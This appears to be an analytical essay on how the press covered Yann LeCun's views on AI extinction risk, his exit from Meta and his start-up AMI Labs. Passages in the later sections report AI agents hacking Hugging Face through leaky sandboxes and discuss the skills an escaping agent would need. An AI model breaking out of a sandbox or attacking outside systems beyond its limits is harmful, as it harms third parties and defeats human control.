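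The Munk debate audience had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and such people can differ greatly from everyone else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event with a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before anyone spoke, the median answer was about 50%, compared with the researchers' 5%. The study attributes much of the gap to self-selection, along with changes to the question and the two years of AI progress between the surveys. The Munk vote likewise shows how one interested audience responded to a long debate, so it is weak evidence of how newspaper readers respond to two sentences from LeCun.

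### Whether extinction stories crowd out other worries

Mitchell told the Toronto audience that talk of extinction was a dangerous distraction from problems such as misinformation and bias. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a version of that claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits.

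Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more. This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry. It doesn't settle whether extinction stories take newspaper space or politicians' time away from other problems, which is a large part of the complaint. The experiments also didn't include a skeptic's reply to the warning, so they can't show whether quoting LeCun would cancel the extra concern.

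### What disclosure does to trust

Medicine offers a better test than journalism of how people respond to a declared financial interest. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues sent summaries of invented drug trials to American doctors, 269 of whom responded. The researchers randomly varied each trial's rigor and whether the summary listed the funder as a drug company, listed it as the government's National Institutes of Health, or didn't mention funding.

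When a summary named a company as the funder, the doctors rated the trial as less rigorous and were less willing to prescribe the drug than when it mentioned no funding. The odds ratio for willingness to prescribe was 0.68 compared with no funding mentioned and 0.52 compared with government funding, where 1 would mean no effect. The doctors marked down company-funded trials by a similar amount whether the trial was strong or weak.

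Newspaper readers may react less strongly than the doctors, who have heard for years about drug companies influencing research. Few readers know why a company would give away an AI model, so a bare job title, which is all most reports gave for LeCun, might have very little effect. A sentence explaining Meta's interest in open weights would probably have more, but if readers behave like the doctors, it would lower their trust in his good arguments as much as in his bad ones. Reporters can reduce that problem by printing his reasoning next to the disclosure, so that readers can judge his argument as well as his employer.

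## Coverage of his departure from Meta and of his views since

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025, and his view of extinction risk did not change once the company stopped paying him. In October 2026 he told Fortune that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. By then, however, he had a new company with its own interest in what people believe about AI.

### From the first report to $1.03 billion

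The Financial Times first reported on 11 November 2025 that LeCun had told colleagues he planned to leave Meta within months, and that he was in early talks to raise money for a start-up that would build world models. Fortune relayed the report the same day in *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025).

LeCun confirmed his departure in a memo to staff on 19 November. Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) cited a person familiar with Meta's plans as saying that the company intended to be a partner in the start-up but was still settling the details. The Associated Press (2025) reported that LeCun wrote on social media that some of the research would overlap with Meta's commercial interests and some would not.

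The start-up became Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, with LeCun as executive chairman and Alexandre LeBrun, the founder of a French health-technology company, as chief executive. In December, *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025) reported that the company hoped to raise €500 million. On 10 March 2026 it announced that it had raised $1.03 billion (about €890 million). According to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), the investors included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, and they valued the company at $3.5 billion before their investment. The new money brought that valuation to about $4.5 billion.

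It is unclear whether the partnership with Meta went ahead. Smith's December article said that Meta would not invest but still planned to work with AMI Labs. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported that in March, four months after naming Meta as a partner, LeCun was "talking with Meta" about possibly using the technology in its Ray-Ban smart glasses. Neither company appears to have announced an agreement since. LeCun may therefore have kept some commercial tie to Meta after leaving its payroll.

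### What the departure reports explained

The table compares six accounts of why he left.

| Report | Reasons it gives | Closest it comes to the danger of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Smith, November 2025 | Meta's turn to LLM products; a new boss, Alexandr Wang; about 600 job cuts; the decline of FAIR | Nothing |
| SiliconANGLE, November 2025 | Wang; layoffs; a chaotic workplace; world models | LeCun's house-cat post, read as a forecast |
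| Associated Press, November 2025 | Meta's "superintelligence" team under Wang; job cuts; doubts about LLMs | Says some safety advocates find open models too risky |
| The Independent, November 2025 | Meta's growing focus on LLMs; the wider reach of an independent company | Nothing |
| Smith, December 2025 | Meta's LLM strategy under Wang; Silicon Valley's fixation on generative AI | Nothing |
| Financial Times interview, January 2026 | Internal politics; LLM enthusiasts around Wang; uses that did not interest Meta | A joke about world domination |

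None of the six reported LeCun's position on extinction risk or discussed what his exit implied for what he had said about it as a Meta employee. They largely agreed on why he left. In June 2025 Meta had invested $14.3 billion in the data-labeling company Scale AI and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Wang, who became LeCun's boss. Briefly's *Meta's star AI scientist Yann LeCun plans to leave for own startup*, which excerpts an Ars Technica report, said this appeared to be "a sharp rebuke of LeCun's approach to AI". The Independent's *Meta loses Yann LeCun, its chief scientist* (2025) did not mention Wang and focused on LLMs. Gizmodo's *‘Imagine a Cube Floating in the Air’* also attributed the exit to his enthusiasm for world models.

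SiliconANGLE reprinted his 2024 house-cat post, in which he argued that work on controlling superhuman AI was premature, but interpreted it only as a claim that superintelligence is a long way off.

A short news story could defensibly leave out extinction. LeCun had clashed with Meta over LLMs and over who ran its research, and nothing suggests that he left over a disagreement about danger. But for more than two years his job at Meta had been a reason to treat his reassurances with care, and that reason was changing as he left. The Associated Press came closest to telling readers this when it mentioned the dispute over open models.

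### Pressure over language models

In January 2026 the Financial Times published *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, a long lunch interview in which LeCun talked about pressure inside Meta. The interviewer, Heikkilä, had set him in "stark opposition" to Hinton and Bengio in a 2023 piece for MIT Technology Review. He told her that staying had become politically difficult and that the people hired for Meta's superintelligence project were "completely LLM-pilled". He was sure that many people at Meta, "including perhaps Alex", wanted him to stop telling the world that LLMs were a dead end on the way to superintelligence, but he said his integrity as a scientist would not let him stop.

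LeCun was describing what he believed his colleagues wanted, and he did not say that anyone had ordered him to keep quiet. He also said that Wang "isn't telling me what to do". But Meta had by then staked its AI products on LLMs, so the interview is still good evidence that he would contradict his employer on a subject that mattered to it.

LeCun's public rejection of Meta's main technology makes clear that he was not the company's mouthpiece, but it is much weaker evidence that he formed his view of extinction risk independently. That view suited Meta, so nobody there had an obvious reason to press him on it, and the company could still have influenced him on points where they agreed.

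Heikkilä's interview also adds to the evidence that LeCun believed in openness before Meta profited from it. When Zuckerberg recruited him in 2013, one of his three conditions was that the new laboratory publish its results. Nine years later, after ChatGPT appeared, he "insisted" that Meta release its Llama model openly. His belief in openness is therefore very unlikely to have come from Meta's open-weights strategy.

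By January he was openly criticizing Meta, calling Wang "inexperienced" and admitting that the published test results for its Llama 4 model "were fudged a little bit". Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) said he had "lashed out", and traced the quarrel to an opinion about LLMs that he had held since the start of the ChatGPT era. If he had been hiding worries about extinction for Meta's sake, this would have been a natural time to admit them.

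The published interview contains no question about extinction. The danger of AI came up only in a joke about LeCun "plotting world domination" in Paris. He preferred "total world assistance", because domination "sounds scary with AI". He then described his new technology as a path toward superintelligence, which would have been a good time to ask how he planned to control it. His interview with The New York Times later that month was also about LLMs, and NYU (2026) summarized it as a warning that the industry was heading toward a "dead end".

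### "Zero concerns" in October 2026

Extinction returned to the headlines on 1 October with *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), a Fortune interview conducted near AMI Labs' New York offices. Its first paragraph introduced the three Turing Award winners and called LeCun the only one "not deeply concerned" about AI's risks. Reporters had cast him this way since 2023 and evidently continued to do so after he left Meta.

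Fortune's headline applied LeCun's phrase "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the article he used it about a recent run of incidents with rogue AI agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. On extinction, he said he was not worried "at all". The error spread to Fortune's morning newsletter and to the headline of *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta* on the French site Developpez.com. Constantin (2026) kept the two remarks separate in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, written for The Next Web.

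Merging them barely distorts LeCun's view of extinction, but it hides the more surprising claim, which was about incidents that had already happened. He called them "totally preventable" and blamed people. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, but their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

In June 2023, LeCun had told Kahn that people were not stupid enough to give great power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes. That reassurance depended on competent developers, but he now thought that some of the world's leading laboratories could not build a sandbox properly and that many lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Forlini noted that an OpenAI safety researcher had just named the same weakness in security as one of the main reasons AI might cause "great harm to the world". LeCun drew the opposite conclusion from it.

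LeCun can reasonably answer that AI, like aviation, will have early failures that engineers find and fix. The Hugging Face hack was such a failure, and it killed nobody. But it also fits Russell's standard example of the danger, an agent that causes harm by doing exactly what people asked. A better sandbox solves the problem only while engineers are better at closing leaks than agents are at finding them.

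His main opponent also changed in the retellings. Forlini began with Hinton and Bengio but devoted much more space to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whom LeCun called "completely deluded" and "crazy". LeCun said that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a strong interest in AI risk. He also pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to a co-founder of a large philanthropy aligned with the movement.

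LeCun's explanation of why other people warn about AI has changed more than his view of the danger. He had earlier accused chief executives of trying to capture regulators and of wanting their products to seem powerful. In October 2026 he called the talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and attributed it to paranoia. Chief executives can have mixed motives, but if the warnings are terrible marketing, it is harder to explain them as a way to sell products.

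### Seoul, 12 October

Eleven days after the Fortune interview, LeCun spoke in Seoul about AI in industry. 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* ("Yann LeCun: AI domination of humanity 'is science fiction'") that he rejected calls from Amodei, Sam Altman and others to slow AI development. He said that today's AI was not smart enough to control humanity. He argued that no superhuman system could suddenly appear and take over, because AI improves gradually and in many separate fields. He also said that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets.

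He said that, except in mathematics and software development, current AI only reproduces knowledge that people have already accumulated. He had not made this exception three years earlier, when his 2023 MIT slides listed mathematics among the things LLMs were not good at. He had changed his mind about some of what current AI can do, but not about its danger.

Software is an awkward exception for him. An AI agent writes and runs software to break into a company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July, or to help build its successor. His argument that present systems are too weak to threaten anyone was always meant to cover the near term, and it is less reassuring if their strongest skills include those an escaping agent would need. The Korean article reported the exception in half a sentence and did not pursue it.

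LeCun also said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. In February he had called LLMs "intrinsically unsafe". The statements are compatible if he meant that fine-tuning reduces the danger without removing it, but someone who read only the first would get a very different idea of his views from someone who read only the second.

Other newspapers covered the same visit as a business story. Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*, led The Korea Herald's report with his prediction that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand the physical world. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, stressed what Korean manufacturers could contribute. AFP made a similar choice in Paris in 2023, leading with his criticism of generative AI while the BBC led with extinction.

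The calls to slow down became more concrete on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported for Axios that Anthropic had put off training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns, and that OpenAI had echoed the call for guardrails. LeCun had already stated his opposition in Seoul, but any response he made to these announcements in the first days of December did not become a prominent story. This is weak evidence against the idea that reporters always go to him for the other side, since it covers only a few days.

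### How reports treated his stake in AMI Labs

AMI Labs claims that LLMs are a dead end and that world models will be controllable, and it gains if investors and customers believe both claims. The Express Tribune's *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun's AMI raises $1.03 billion* (2026) reprinted the company's announcement that it was building systems that are "controllable and safe", and called the company a test of LeCun's belief that LLMs fall short. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* described the start-up as "explicitly premised on not using LLMs, and on beating them". It put the chance of a world model beating the best LLMs on a real benchmark by 2028 at 21%.

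Business stories could hardly omit LeCun's financial interest, because it was their subject. Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta’s ex AI boss is convinced his former employer is betting on*, reported in a Fortune headline that LeCun had raised $1 billion to prove Meta wrong, so readers learn at once that a lot of money depends on his being right.

Brown University (2026) treated the same money as support for his argument. Its report of a talk that spring quoted him as saying that "hundreds of billions" of dollars had been bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence, which he called "complete BS". The report added that investors "seem to be coming around" to his view, citing AMI Labs' $1 billion as evidence. By LeCun's figures, investors had put hundreds of times as much into LLMs.

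Stories about AI's dangers varied in how much they disclosed about LeCun's new company. Forlini named it as AMI Labs and covered LeCun's plans for it. The Next Web made the company's business easier to spot by explaining under its headline that AMI Labs was "building world models for industry". The Korean article gave his post at the company in its first sentence, but reported his view that robots need a completely new kind of AI without adding that his company hopes to supply it.

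In Fortune's newsletter, Edwards (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yann LeCun*, summarized Forlini's interview three hours after it appeared. The summary kept "deluded", "crazy" and the remark about leaky sandboxes, but called LeCun only an "AI pioneer". Readers saw a famous scientist insult the head of an AI company and were not told that he chaired another one. All eleven of the reports from 2023 and 2024 that were graded on disclosure had at least named his job at Meta.

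LeCun's commercial interest matters more in an argument with Amodei than it did in one with Hinton. Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells the technology that AMI Labs hopes to replace, so LeCun gains if people think Amodei has poor judgment. A reporter could have disclosed this by adding that LeCun's company is developing an alternative to Anthropic's models.

### What his change of employer can show

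Comparing LeCun before and after Meta works only for claims on which his old and new interests differ.

| LeCun's claim | Effect on Meta while he worked there | Effect on AMI Labs | Change since he left |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence | Harmful | Helpful | Same conclusion, but he now excepts mathematics and software from his criticism |
| AI will not cause human extinction | Helpful, because it supported open releases | Helpful, because the company is working toward human-level AI | None |
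| Engineers can make AI controllable by building in objectives | Little direct effect | Helpful, because the company sells this idea | None |
| Developers should not have to slow down | Helpful | Mostly helpful, though a limit on LLMs alone might hurt its rivals | None |

LeCun's view of LLMs annoyed Meta when he worked there and could now make his own company valuable. He has held it throughout, so money is a poor explanation for it. His interests on extinction risk never reversed in this way, because both companies benefited from public calm about AI.

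An unchanged opinion still counts a little against the idea that Meta's payroll produced it. Suppose a reader begins by thinking there is a 30% chance that it did. If the opinion was sincere, LeCun would almost certainly have kept it after leaving, say with a probability of 98%. If Meta's money produced it, he might still have kept it, because of AMI Labs and his reputation, with a probability of perhaps 80%. Bayes' rule then lowers the reader's 30% to

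0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.98) ≈ 26%

If he had retired with no new company and no reputation to protect, the 80% might have been 30%, and the same calculation would have lowered the reader's estimate to about 12%. The probabilities are invented, but they show how much weaker the test became when he founded AMI Labs.

Concern for his reputation alone could have kept LeCun from changing his view. He had argued since at least 2019 that people should not fear a machine takeover, and had called the idea preposterous in front of the world's press. Changing his mind would have meant conceding to Hinton and Bengio on the question newspapers most often used to contrast him with them. It was still possible, since both of them had changed their own minds in public and become more prominent as a result.

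LeCun's statements from 2019 are better evidence of where his view came from than his departure is. He was making much the same case before Meta had a Llama model to release, so the open-weights strategy can't be the source of his view. Facebook did pay him in 2019, and a company that uses AI everywhere would rather the public didn't fear it. But that motive is much vaguer than the one critics had in mind in 2023.

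### Hinton's exit and LeCun's

The press treated Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 as a warning about AI. ITPro's *Who is Yann LeCun?*, a profile from LeCun's time at Meta, opened by saying that Hinton had "quit a job at Google to speak out about the dangers of AI", and then introduced LeCun as the former student who thought AI was dumber than a cat. The contrast makes LeCun's doubt look flippant by suggesting that Hinton gave up his job to give his warning, though Hinton has since said he left because of his age.

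Reporters had a good reason to cover Hinton's and LeCun's departures differently. Hinton announced as he left that he had changed his mind, which was news, while LeCun still held the opinion he had always held. LeCun was also starting a company, and his quarrel with Wang made a better business story than repeating his views on extinction.

Neither Hinton's departure from Google nor LeCun's from Meta shows how much the employer influenced his views. Hinton's reasons for his new fears were technical, and he might have reached the same conclusion if he had stayed at Google. He thought leaving made his praise of Google more credible. Leaving Meta would have made LeCun's reassurances more credible too if he had gone back to being only a professor at NYU.
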